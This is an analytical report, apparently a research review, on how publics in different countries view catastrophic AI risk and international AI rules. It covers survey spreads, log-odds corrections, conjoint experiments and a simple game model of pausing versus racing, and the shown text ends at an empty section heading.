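Comparing questions from different surveys can be misleading. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI varied by about 34 points across 25 countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. In 2023, Deltapoll found that agreement with the extinction statement varied by only 16 points across nine rich countries. Pew interviewed most people by phone or in person, while Deltapoll surveyed people online. The smaller spread in Deltapoll's survey may not mean that countries agree more about catastrophe, because differences in countries, timing or method could also explain it.

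Many of these problems cancel out if the same people answer both questions. For example, a panel that attracts too many AI enthusiasts in Italy will distort Italy's answers to both. But a poor translation may affect only one question, and people who tend to agree with any statement will inflate the results of an agree-or-disagree question more than those of a multiple-choice question.

### Measuring how far countries differ

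The simplest measure is the spread, the gap in percentage points between the countries with the highest and lowest shares. It uses only two countries, and it tends to grow as a survey adds more, because a larger group is more likely to include an extreme case. The standard deviation uses every country. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each country's share and the average share, and it shows roughly how far a typical country is from that average.

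Both measures tend to be small when few people choose a particular answer. Shares can't fall below zero, so if the average is 13%, no country can be more than 13 points below it. A large spread would also require very large relative differences between countries. If two countries are 24 points apart at 25% and 49%, the second share is about twice the first, but if they are at 1% and 25%, it is 25 times the first. The spread for a rare answer is therefore nearly always small. This is called a floor effect, and the same thing happens near 100%.

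Log-odds reduce this problem. If a share p of people give an answer, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If a frightening event doubled the odds of fearing AI in every country, a country at 10% would rise to 18%, and a country at 50% would rise to 67%. The first would rise by 8 percentage points and the second by 17, but both would rise by 0.69 on the log-odds scale.

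Percentage points alone will mislead when comparing how much countries agree on two questions if one answer is much rarer than the other. They are still the right measure for some purposes, such as when a government counting votes needs to know how many people are afraid, rather than the log odds.

### YouGov's nine countries

English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026) give national figures from YouGov's August 2025 survey. The share of people who expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI was 49% in Spain, 42% in Denmark, 36% in Italy, 35% in Germany, 31% in France, 28% in both Britain and Canada, and 25% in both Australia and the United States. The shares span 24 points, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

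The share of respondents who put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction ranged from 9% to 16% across the nine countries and averaged 13%. The standard deviation must therefore be between about 1.7 and 3.5 points, whatever the figures for the countries in between. Measured in percentage points, the countries differed at least twice as much about benefits as about extinction.

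On the log-odds scale, the gap between the highest and lowest countries is 1.06 for benefits and 0.66 for extinction, which is a much smaller difference. The ratio of the highest share to the lowest is 1.96 for benefits and 1.78 for extinction, which are closer still. (The ratio is a less reliable measure because it depends on which answer we count. Among people who did *not* choose AI, the ratio is only 1.08. The log-odds gap is the same either way.)

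We estimate from these numbers that about three-quarters of the apparent convergence is a floor effect, caused by the low level of the extinction shares. If the countries had differed as much about extinction as about benefits on the log-odds scale, but at the same low level, their shares would have run from about 7.5% to 19%, a spread of 11 points. The low level alone would therefore cut the spread from 24 points to 11, and only the further drop from 11 to 7 would reflect closer agreement.

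YouGov's question about jobs shows the same effect, though it doesn't involve extinction. The share of people who expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created varied by 21 points between countries, from 45% to 66%, while the share who expected it to create more jobs varied by only 8, from 6% to 14%. The smaller range doesn't mean that countries agree more about job creation, since both figures come from the same question and the gaps are similar in log-odds, at 0.86 for job destruction and 0.94 for job creation.

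Whether countries still agree more about extinction than about benefits also depends on which question is used to measure views of benefits. When YouGov asked people how positive they felt about AI in general, the share who felt positive ranged from 25% of Britons and Americans to 37% of Spaniards. That log-odds gap of 0.57 is smaller than the gap for extinction. Countries disagreed most about whether AI would bring more drawbacks than benefits, with the share expecting this ranging from 14% of Danes to 36% of Americans, a log-odds gap of 1.24.

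Nuclear war is a better example of a catastrophe that countries agree about. A majority in each of the nine countries, between 53% and 65%, chose it as a likely cause of extinction. The 12-point spread is wider than AI's, but the gap in log-odds is only 0.50.

### Public First's six countries

The September 2026 poll for Politico is a better test because neither answer was rare. Across countries, the share of people who saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity ranged from 55% to 65%, and the share who wanted more powerful models ranged from 30.6% to 39.8%. The gaps are 10 and 9.2 percentage points, or 0.42 and 0.41 in log-odds. By either measure, countries agreed no more about catastrophe than about wanting more powerful models.

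Wanting more powerful models is a policy choice, though, and it depends on more than the benefits people expect. Someone might expect great benefits from AI and still want to wait, or expect few and want to stay ahead of a rival. Vesti.az reports that 40% of Donald Trump's voters thought the United States should keep up with other countries even at some extra risk. If the option to build more powerful models mentioned rivalry, some people probably chose it more because of competition with China than because of benefits such as better medicine. A question about benefits alone might have produced a wider or narrower spread between countries.

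Counting different answers about extinction doesn't show closer agreement between countries. The share who thought the risk very low or non-existent ranged from 22% to 33% across countries, a log-odds gap of 0.56. 17% of Americans thought destruction almost certain, compared with an average of about 11% in the other five countries, a difference of only 6 points but about 0.5 in log-odds. The gap between the highest and lowest countries must be at least as large.

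The six countries were most alike in the share of people who wanted to slow AI down, which ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% (a gap of 5.7 points, or 0.23 in log-odds). People could choose this answer because they were content with present AI, so the similarity may have little to do with shared fear.

### Deltapoll's nine countries

Deltapoll's 2023 survey allows only part of the comparison. Agreement with the extinction statement ranged from 40% to 56% across countries, a log-odds gap of 0.65. On whether AI brings more risks or benefits, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's summary gives only the more common view in each country. A full comparison would need the share in each country who saw more benefits than risks, which is in separate data tables.

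Even so, more people agreed than disagreed with the extinction statement in all nine countries, while on risks and benefits, six countries leaned towards risks and three towards benefits. This is some evidence of convergence, and a diplomat may care more about the direction of opinion than its level. But it is a weak test because preventing extinction is hard to oppose, so we would expect more agreement than disagreement everywhere even if countries differed greatly in how worried they were.

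The variation between countries in agreement with the extinction statement was also typical of the survey. Agreement varied by 16 points, compared with 17 for support for independent safety testing and 14 for support for a government-backed safety institute.

### How much spread comes from chance

Even if opinion were identical in every country, random samples would produce different results. The standard error of each result is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the sample size. The usual margin of error is 1.96 times that. With equal samples from six such countries, the highest result would be on average about 2.5 standard errors above the lowest, and with nine countries, about 3.

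Deltapoll's samples averaged 1,129 people. At 48% agreement, the standard error is 1.5 points, so chance alone would produce a spread of about 4.4 points across countries. The actual spread was 16 points, so most of it must have come from real differences in opinion or differences in how people use the answer options.

The Express Tribune reports that the Politico poll sampled 2,064 people in the United States. If the other countries' samples were equally large, chance alone would produce a spread of about 2.7 points on the extinction question. If those samples had only 1,000 people each, the spread would be about 3.9 points. Public First found a spread of 10 points, well above either figure.

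Chance matters more in YouGov's survey. The American sample was 1,128 people, and the August samples in YouGov's *Eurotrack Survey Results* (2025), a regular poll in six European countries, ranged from 1,008 in France to 2,323 in Germany. If YouGov used samples of about 1,100 for its AI questions, chance alone would produce a spread of 3 points on extinction. Weighting raises this figure. YouGov's margin of error for its weighted American sample is 3.8 points, about 1.3 times that of a simple random sample. If the same was true elsewhere, nine countries with identical opinions would typically show a spread of about 4 points, while YouGov found 7.

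Random variation has therefore exaggerated the differences on extinction more than the differences on benefits. A rough correction (the square root of the observed spread squared minus the chance spread squared) leaves a spread of just under 6 points for extinction and a little over 23 for benefits. The log-odds gaps become about 0.55 for extinction and 1.03 for benefits. This slightly strengthens the case for some real convergence in YouGov's survey, though the low level of responses on extinction still accounts for about 70% of the difference in points. The case remains fragile because the margin of error on the difference between the two log-odds gaps is about 0.4, as large as that difference was before the correction.

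The table compares the measures. Its chance column assumes simple random sampling, with 1,100 people per country for YouGov, 2,064 for Public First and the actual average for Deltapoll. Accounting for weighting would increase every figure in that column.

| Survey | Answer | Lowest to highest | Spread in points | Log-odds gap | Spread expected from chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2025, nine countries | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 25% to 49% | 24 | 1.06 | 4.2 | English and colleagues |
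| Same | AI has more drawbacks than benefits | 14% to 36% | 22 | 1.24 | 3.9 | English and colleagues |
| Same | AI is a top-three cause of extinction | 9% to 16% | 7 | 0.66 | 3.0 | YouGov |
| Same | Nuclear war is a top-three cause of extinction | 53% to 65% | 12 | 0.50 | 4.4 | YouGov |
| Same | AI will destroy more jobs than it creates | 45% to 66% | 21 | 0.86 | 4.5 | YouGov |
| Same | AI will create more jobs than it destroys | 6% to 14% | 8 | 0.94 | 2.7 | YouGov |
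| Public First, 2026, six countries | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 55% to 65% | 10 | 0.42 | 2.7 | Vesti.az |
| Same | Build more powerful models | 30.6% to 39.8% | 9.2 | 0.41 | 2.7 | Vesti.az |
| Same | AI has gone far enough and should slow down | 45.1% to 50.8% | 5.7 | 0.23 | 2.8 | Vesti.az |
| Deltapoll, 2023, nine countries | Agrees with the extinction statement | 40% to 56% | 16 | 0.65 | 4.4 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
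| Same | Independent experts should test powerful AI | 59% to 76% | 17 | 0.79 | 4.1 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| Same | Supports a government-backed safety institute | 51% to 65% | 14 | 0.58 | 4.4 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |

### Similar countries, divided people

Two countries can have nearly the same average even when people within each country disagree. In the Politico poll, the share of people who saw at least a moderate risk ranged from 55% in one country to 65% in another. Two people picked at random, one from each of these countries, would give different answers 48.5% of the time, about as often as two people from the first country (49.5%).

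The same is true in YouGov's survey. If its nine countries are weighted equally, differences between countries account for less than 3% of the variation between individuals on AI's benefits, and about 1% at most on extinction.

Differences between groups of Americans can be as large as differences between countries. In the Politico poll, Kamala Harris's voters and Trump's differed by 10 points on the risk of destruction, the same as the spread across all six countries. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 25% of people in the American Northeast chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11% in the West. That gap is twice the spread across nine countries, although the regional samples were small (200 people in the Northeast and 261 in the West).

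Within the United States, men and women agree more about catastrophe from AI than about its benefits, but age groups show the opposite pattern. In 2025, 33% of men and 17% of women expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI, while 16% of men and 17% of women chose it as a likely cause of extinction. The log-odds gap is 0.88 for benefits and 0.07 for extinction, so a floor effect can't explain the difference. Among age groups, the share expecting more benefits than drawbacks varied only from 23% to 30%, but 21% of adults under 30 chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11% of those 65 and over. People who disagree about AI's benefits don't seem to generally agree about its worst dangers.

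Comparisons between countries can also hide growing divisions within them. In 2023, liberals and conservatives in the United States were three points apart in their concern that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov. By September 2026 they were 17 points apart. If the same happened elsewhere, national averages could stay close while support for a treaty came to depend on which party was in power.

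People may also divide over AI along similar lines in different countries. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries. The survey found sharp divisions over generative AI and jobs, with very similar patterns in each country. Social Europe reports that men were more positive than women about AI in all nine countries that the polling company Mandate surveyed in 2026. Neither survey was about catastrophe. If fear of catastrophe divides people in similar ways everywhere, supporters of a treaty would find allies in the same groups across countries, and so would opponents.

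### What the countries might be agreeing about

A low, similar share in every country may mean that publics agree the risk is minor. English and colleagues note that AI's average of 13% was one point below the share who chose "the bees dying out", and conclude that people seem unlikely to consider AI an existential threat. That conclusion goes too far, because people could choose only three causes. Still, at least 84% of people in every country left AI out, which counts against treating the 7-point spread as evidence of a shared fear. A government could cite the same result as a reason to do nothing.

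Countries can also look alike because many of their people haven't made up their minds. In Mandate's survey, the share who were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know was 41% in Germany, 43% in Poland, 44% in France and 45% in Italy and Hungary. This 4-point spread is smaller than any in the table above, but it shows no common position that a negotiator could use. Opinion in those countries could still move in different directions.

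Countries can have similar averages near 50% while the public in each is split. Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025) found that 50% of Canadians saw AI as a threat to humanity, 37% saw it as an opportunity and 13% were not sure. If every country had those figures, there would be no difference between countries, but any government that signed a strict treaty would face a large group of voters who saw AI mainly as an opportunity.

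### Beyond Western countries

YouGov surveyed nine countries and Public First six, all of them Western, which may have narrowed the spread on both questions. Deltapoll also surveyed Japan, Singapore and South Korea. South Korea had the highest agreement with the extinction statement, so leaving it out could only have made the countries look more alike. On the Ipsos question about a rogue AI program, the figures for India, Indonesia and China were much higher than the 27% average that World Economic Forum (2023) reports.

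But Western countries don't always agree about danger. In GlobeScan's survey of 33 markets, the share of young people who called AI's dangers "very serious" ranged from 12% to 40%, a log-odds gap of 1.59. Western countries alone covered almost that whole range, from 13% in Italy to 40% in the United States. The narrow spread in answers to YouGov's extinction question may therefore be due more to the question than to similarity between Western publics.

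Adding more countries would not necessarily weaken the case for convergence. People in Asia, Africa and Latin America often differ sharply from those in North America over AI's benefits, so the spread on benefits would probably grow. If the spread on catastrophe grew by less, the convergence would be stronger worldwide than in the West. Public First's June 2026 survey may be a good first test. GZERO Media reports results from it on AI's effect on society and on people's main concerns, in both emerging and advanced economies. Comparing the national figures would show whether countries agree more about AI as a concern than as a benefit, although people can worry about AI without fearing catastrophe.

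### Have countries grown more alike?

Pollsters need to repeat the same questions in the same countries to find out whether those countries are growing more alike. They have done this much more often for general attitudes than for catastrophe. Ready Research's database has a group of 124 questions from 37 countries about AI's risks and benefits in general. Its four groups on extinction, catastrophe or loss of control contain only 33 questions in total, and none covers more than 10 countries. The largest of the four has 13 questions from 10 countries, so few can be repeats if each one covers a single country. *Surveys of public opinion on AI* (AI Impacts, 2022, updated until January 2024) lists at least seven global surveys, and only Deltapoll's has AI safety in its title.

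YouGov has the longest series of polls on the likely causes of human extinction, but mainly for Britain. *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 5% of Britons chose AI as one of the three most likely causes in 2016. The figure had risen to about 17% by 2023, with most of the increase coming suddenly after six years of tracking. In August 2025 it was at most 16%, the highest figure among the nine countries surveyed. YouGov has also tracked the question in the United States, so the two countries could be compared over time, but that comparison can't show trends elsewhere.

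The evidence on benefits is better, and some of it suggests that countries are diverging. The share of Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks has fallen, while the international figure that Stanford HAI reports has risen. But a change in one country isn't enough to show whether the differences between countries have grown overall.

Ipsos' surveys for Google could provide broader evidence on general attitudes. Ipsos (2024) covered 17 countries in late 2023, Ipsos (2025) covered 21 a year later, and Ipsos (2026) covered 21 in autumn 2025, with about 1,000 adults surveyed online per country. Because the list of countries changed, comparisons across years should use only the countries in all three surveys, which include Germany, India and Singapore. Otherwise, a new country with unusual views could make it look as if opinion had diverged.

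Rising agreement within countries can also look like growing similarity between them. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Preliminary survey results* (2023) reports that publics in the United States and Europe "overwhelmingly and increasingly" agree that AI needs careful management. As the share who agree approaches 100% in each country, the differences between countries have to shrink, as they also do when shares approach zero. Only a comparison in log-odds could show whether the countries had become more alike apart from this effect.

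Public First could start a proper series on catastrophe by repeating its September 2026 questions in the same six countries, but small changes would be hard to detect. With 1,000 people surveyed in each country, the change in the gap between two countries has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the spread on extinction could fall from 10 points to 6 by chance alone.

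## Do people want international rules for AI?

In most countries studied, people slightly prefer international rules for AI to national ones. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, are exceptions. Chinese respondents prefer national rules, and Americans have no clear preference. People care much more about whether the rules put safety first than about whether they are international. Those who see AI as risky care even more about putting safety first, but they are not much keener than others on international rules.

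Ordinary survey questions reveal little about whether people want international rules for AI, because nearly everyone agrees that AI needs some control. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2023 survey of Europeans and Americans, 91% agreed that AI requires careful management, but this doesn't show who they think should manage it or what they would give up for that.

### How a conjoint experiment works

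A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between whole proposals whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. The 14,239 respondents came from online panels, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. One pair looked like this:

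| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Its authors would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would apply at the | national level | international level |

Someone who chooses Proposal 1 may want safety, trust governments or dislike international rules, and a single choice can't show which. But the features varied at random across about 128,000 pairs, so proposals with international rules were as likely as those with national rules to favour safety or to come from governments. Researchers can therefore calculate the share of proposals with international rules that people chose, which is called the marginal mean. A marginal mean of 50% indicates that a feature neither helped nor hurt a proposal on average, and 55% that it helped.

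The gap between two marginal means understates how strongly people preferred one option when they had to choose between the two. For example, both proposals in a pair had the same purpose about 43% of the time, so purpose could not affect those choices. If q is the share of people who chose safety when the proposals differed in purpose, the gap is about 0.57 × (2q − 1). A gap of 12.5 points therefore means that people chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time when the proposals differed in purpose.

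As with any average, a marginal mean of 50% could come from a public that doesn't care or from one that is evenly split.

### Safety comes first

Across the seven countries, the gap between safety and innovation was 12.5 points. The gaps between government and private rules and between international and national rules were each about 3 points. When one proposal was international and the other national, people chose the international one only about 53% of the time. This preference is weak, but a gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance in a sample this large.

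People also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The estimated average rating was about 4.8 for the most popular combination (safety, government and international) and 4.5 for the least popular (innovation, firms and national). Most people apparently would not be very upset if they got the kind of regulation they hadn't chosen.

The results in Lundgren and Tallberg's supplement vary widely between countries, which the overall figures don't show. In the table, a positive number means people favoured the option named first in the column heading, and the figure after "±" is the margin of error. The last column adds up the effects to estimate how often people would choose a proposal for international safety rules set by governments over a random alternative.

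| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Government over firms (points) | International over national (points) | Would choose international government safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 ± 1.8 | −2.6 ± 1.8 | 4.6 ± 1.6 | 56% |
| China | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 10.5 ± 1.5 | −4.0 ± 1.3 | 54% |
| Germany | 21.0 ± 1.4 | 5.7 ± 1.5 | 4.2 ± 1.3 | 65% |
| India | 3.0 ± 3.2 | 1.6 ± 3.1 | 5.4 ± 2.8 | 55% |
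| South Africa | 14.2 ± 3.4 | −3.0 ± 3.5 | 7.0 ± 3.1 | 59% |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 ± 2.4 | 5.2 ± 3.0 | 3.4 ± 2.9 | 65% |
| United States | 16.8 ± 1.5 | 2.8 ± 1.5 | 0.4 ± 1.3 | 60% |

Respondents in all seven countries leaned towards safety over innovation, but the strength of the preference varied by 21 points. It was not statistically significant in China and fell just short of significance in India. When they had to choose between the two, British respondents chose safety almost 70% of the time and Chinese respondents about 51%. This gap may be a bigger problem for a treaty on AI safety than Chinese coolness towards international rules, because it concerns the treaty's purpose.

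Some of India's uncertainty comes from the sample. Only 5% of the Indian respondents had little education, so the weighting counted some of them up to 17 times. Without weights, the preference for safety becomes statistically significant in both India and China, though it remains much weaker than in Europe. Inattention doesn't explain the Chinese result. About 69% of Chinese respondents passed a demanding attention check, one of the highest rates in the study, and limiting the analysis to people who passed changed little in any country.

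Respondents in China also agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in India. This is compatible with a weak preference for safety, because people can want regulation in order to promote a technology. Chinese respondents also rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, but Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this mainly to differences in how people use rating scales. The paired choices avoid this problem because respondents can't choose both proposals.

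The least popular combination overall, private, national-level rules that promote innovation, is close to what Lundgren and Tallberg describe as the American approach. By the same calculation as in the table, Americans would choose it about 40% of the time. The description simplifies American policy, but the result suggests the US government had room to move towards safety without losing public support.

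### The American and Chinese exceptions

In the other five countries, people who had to choose between national and international rules chose international ones 53% to 56% of the time. Differences this small among the five could be due to chance. Chinese respondents chose national rules about 53% or 54% of the time, a preference about as mild as the German one for international rules.

The American figure is close to zero and fairly precise, so a strong preference would have shown up in the experiment. The evidence that Americans differ from every other Western public is weaker. Their difference from Germany is well beyond chance, but their difference from the UK is 3.0 points, within the margin of error of 3.2.

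Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two dominant AI powers are thinking of their national advantage, as people do with trade and environmental policy. A country that expects to lead in AI has less reason to share control of it. Distrust of the rival may matter too. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found that people in both countries trusted their own government most on AI and the rival's least. Fear of contradicting the authorities is a less obvious explanation for the Chinese result. Beijing promotes its own initiative for global AI governance, so a cautious respondent could safely have chosen either answer.

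Other surveys show how much American opinion on international rules depends on the question. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025, asking whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a form of governance, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, ahead of the US government or private firms alone. Yet 72% of all respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

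That result is more favourable to international cooperation than the conjoint experiment's, but by less than it seems. A public-private partnership could be entirely American, and a multinational one could consist of the United States and a few allies. People could choose either answer without accepting a rule binding their own country.

Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, found in its report *AI Governance* that Americans' support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) dropped sharply once the question made clear that the United States would cede control. The conjoint experiment did not mention ceding control, so even its neutral American result may overstate support for a treaty with real obligations.

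A treaty could still appeal to both publics if it combined international rules with other features they like. As the table shows, safety rules that governments set internationally would win more than half the time in every country, including China. Chinese respondents accept this package mainly because governments would write the rules. They would prefer the same package at the national level (58%), or even national government rules that promoted innovation (57%). So public opinion in China doesn't rule out an agreement, but it wouldn't pressure a reluctant government to join one.

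### Does fear make people want international rules?

The case for a treaty depends on whether people who fear AI want countries to deal with it together. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, fear had a clear effect on whether people preferred rules aimed at safety or at innovation, but much less effect on whether they preferred national or international rules. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity favoured safety over innovation much more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity. So did those who found AI's consequences unpredictable and those who expected it to harm them personally.

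A general belief in international cooperation predicted support for international AI rules. Before the experiment, respondents said whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international AI rules, while those who disagreed were almost indifferent between national and international rules. Their indifference is less of an obstacle to negotiating an agreement than opposition would be. Left-right ideology made little difference to any of the three preferences.

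People who saw AI as a risk were no more likely than others to support international cooperation. The correlation between the two views was −0.09, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. The figure pools responses from seven countries, so it may partly reflect national differences, such as China's unusual optimism about AI. Still, a warning that convinces more people that AI is dangerous would probably increase demand for safety more than demand for a treaty.

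Some evidence from the United States points the other way. Sargent and colleagues asked people to rate, on a ten-point scale, how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems for safety. With other attitudes held constant, each extra point raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, and the odds of choosing the US government by about 12%. Americans who most wanted oversight therefore leaned towards multinational bodies. Those more worried about Chinese leadership in AI leaned towards their own government and private firms instead. However, some people may want oversight for reasons other than fear of catastrophe, such as privacy.

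The conjoint experiment did not measure fear of catastrophe, which is the largest gap in this evidence. Respondents were asked whether AI was "an opportunity or a risk to human society", and those who chose any of the three answers on the risk side counted as seeing high risk. This grouped people worried about job losses with people who expected human extinction. If only those who expected extinction want international rules, a small effect in the whole group could hide a large one among them.

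American studies come close to testing whether people who see more risk in AI are more likely to support international rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used perceived risk to predict support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced forms, but a country could adopt both policies alone. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts about 18 specific dangers, some of them existential, and whether companies, governments or international institutions should be responsible for managing the risks. Those are the right two questions to ask the same people, but 400 voters are too few to detect a weak link reliably, and data from one country can't be used to compare countries.

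Even a strong link would not prove that fear causes support. The conjoint experiment varied the proposals at random, but not how dangerous respondents thought AI was. People who worry about AI may differ from others in ways that also affect which rules they like. A better test would be to give a random half of respondents a credible warning about loss of control before they choose between proposals, then check whether they choose international rules more often than the other half.

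### Elites care less about safety

Governments listen to some people more than others. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, with 6,446 who had none of the three. The gap between safety and innovation was 8.5 points smaller among elites. Elites' preference for government over private rules was 8.6 points stronger, but their preference for international rules was only 1.5 points stronger, a difference that could be due to chance.

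This could matter for a treaty, because the people closest to power may want safety rules less than the public does. But the comparison combines seven countries, and the elite group probably includes many people from India and China. In the Indian sample, 58% had high education and 48% had high income, compared with 25% and 13% in the German sample. Respondents in India and China also had the weakest preferences for safety, and those in China had the strongest preference for government rules. Differences between countries may therefore explain some of the gap between elites and the public.

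The elites in this study were also well-off professionals, not ministers or diplomats. Their views are some evidence of opinion in the circles officials come from, but negotiators have information and duties that these professionals do not.

### What kind of international agreement?

Gallego and colleagues asked a different question in their 2024 survey of six countries. Every proposal in their conjoint experiment was for international governance, so the results can't show whether people prefer it to national rules. They show which kind people like best. The proposals varied in four ways:

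- the number of participating countries (40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195)
- who led the work (the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together)
- enforcement (global, multilateral, domestic or none)
- subject (user data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or general risk)

Respondents' strongest preference was for broad participation. They may have thought that an agreement with 160 members would work better than one with 40, or simply that it would be fairer. But a few countries build nearly all of the most advanced AI, so a deal among them could reduce catastrophic risk more than a weaker one among 160. The experiment didn't tell respondents which countries would join.

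Respondents in all six countries preferred UN leadership, including those in China and the United States, the two publics that were least enthusiastic about international rules in the later experiment. Each of these two publics could find a neutral leader more acceptable than the other country.

Respondents also strongly supported some forms of enforcement. Gallego and colleagues had expected some publics might resist enforcement because it takes away sovereignty. Respondents may have liked it because an agreement without enforcement looks pointless, but the proposals did not describe inspections, penalties or costs to their own country.

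Preferences for particular features were again moderate. Judging by the scales of the published charts, marginal means fell roughly between 40% and 55%, so no single feature led people to almost always accept or reject a proposal. These results come from conference slides, and the analysis may have changed since. The University of Oxford's page on one of the three researchers, *Alexander Kuo*, lists work from 2026 but no article on the experiment.

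Respondents were most concerned about autonomous weapons and job losses, but in the conjoint experiment they most favored proposals to protect user data. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that people may think governance works better for data. People already know privacy laws, whereas a global rule on weapons may seem unlikely to hold. If that explanation is right, winning support for a treaty will require persuading people that it could work, as well as that AI is dangerous.

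Lundgren and Tallberg's results by subject are more encouraging for international agreement. Respondents preferred international to national rules by 5.0 points for warfare, 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. People seem more likely to want international rules when the danger crosses borders, as it would if an AI system escaped control. But even for warfare, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules and Americans had no significant preference.

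These preferences may not be very settled. Respondents saw the three subjects in random order, and their preference for international rules was about 2.8 points stronger for the last subject than for the first. That increase is nearly as large as the average preference. People may have been working out their views as they answered, so both supporters and opponents of a treaty might be able to persuade them.

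Opponents might find it easier to persuade the public than supporters would. Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, surveyed people in the same six countries about AI regulation in general, and tested arguments about AI's risks, the costs of regulation and the alternatives to government action. In most policy areas, mentioning the costs reduced support for regulation more than any other argument did. Neither conjoint experiment attached a cost to its proposals, except that one made people choose between safety and innovation.

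### Nobody has tested an agreement on loss of control

Neither experiment asked about an agreement to prevent people from losing control of AI, although most people in nearly every country in the UK government's 2023 survey were worried about this. The closest subject in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment was warfare. Its introduction mentioned arms races, as well as drones and missile systems that can operate "with limited or no human oversight". But a drone that chooses its own targets can still be under an army's control in the sense that matters here, if commanders can recall it or switch it off.

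The closest subject to catastrophic risk in Gallego and colleagues' experiment is "general risk", which is much broader. Respondents who chose a proposal on general risk might have wanted protection from human extinction, or just an agreement that covered every use of AI.

Public views on warfare and data protection suggest opposite predictions about support for an agreement on loss of control. Such an agreement might be popular because the danger crosses borders, as with warfare, or unpopular because people doubt that any rule could contain it. Researchers could test this with a conjoint experiment that adds loss of control as a subject and describes specific measures, such as a limit on training more powerful systems until developers show that they can control them. The experiment would also need to vary the drawbacks, including slower medical progress and the chance that a rival cheats.

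## Would people accept limits if they distrust rival countries?

Most Americans tell pollsters that they would accept stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. But about three-quarters doubt that China would keep an agreement to limit AI. No published experiment seems to have tested how much support for a pause depends on whether rivals join it, and pollsters know even less about what conditions people in China or Europe would set. These conditions matter because fear of AI can lead a country either to seek joint limits or to race for the lead.

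### Restraint or a race

Suppose two countries each choose whether to pause the development of more powerful AI or race. If one races while the other pauses, the racing country gains a lead worth 4 points and the other loses 10. Each country that races also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both, which takes 6 points from each of them. The numbers are invented to show how the incentives work. The first number in each cell is Country A's result and the second is Country B's.

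| | Country B pauses | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A pauses | 0, 0 | −16, −2 |
| Country A races | −2, −16 | −12, −12 |

Both countries do best if both pause. But if A expects B to race, A loses 16 points by pausing and only 12 by racing, so it races too. B would also race if it expected A to.

A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B. If q is the probability that B races, pausing gives A an average of −16q, and racing gives it −2(1 − q) − 12q, or −2 − 10q. Pausing is better only when q is below one-third, so A has to be more than two-thirds sure that B will pause.

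Greater fear of catastrophe can make up for a lack of trust. If each racing country added 9 points of harm instead of 6, A would do better to pause unless it thought B more than five-sixths likely to race. Above 10 points, A would do better to pause whatever B did. If people feared catastrophe less and the harm were only 3 points, the countries would face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A country that raced alone would come out 1 point ahead, so each would be tempted to break a pause even if it were certain the other would keep it, though both would still prefer pausing together (0) to racing together (−6).

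*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. In this model, a moratorium is in a state's own interest when the harm from losing control of AI is large enough relative to the other stakes. The paper cites opinion surveys as one sign that the perceived harm is growing, but notes that public concern doesn't necessarily change policy.

Only some kinds of fear favour restraint, though. If B races, A loses the same 6 points to the danger from B's AI whether or not A pauses, so that danger can't affect A's choice. The fear that A's *own* AI could cause a catastrophe is what makes pausing attractive. People who trust their country to build AI safely and fear only what a rival would build have a reason to want a joint pause, but no reason to pause alone. If their fear also makes falling behind seem worse, they have more reason to race.

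Even a joint pause can fail if one side cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China in which both gain from restraint but each is tempted to advance secretly. The pause holds only if each country can detect a secret advance in time to respond. The less time they have, the more closely they need to monitor each other, and this monitoring may eventually cost more than they are willing to pay. Good monitoring would also help in the simple game, because A could be confident that B was pausing without trusting B's promises.

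### Mutual distrust between Americans and Chinese

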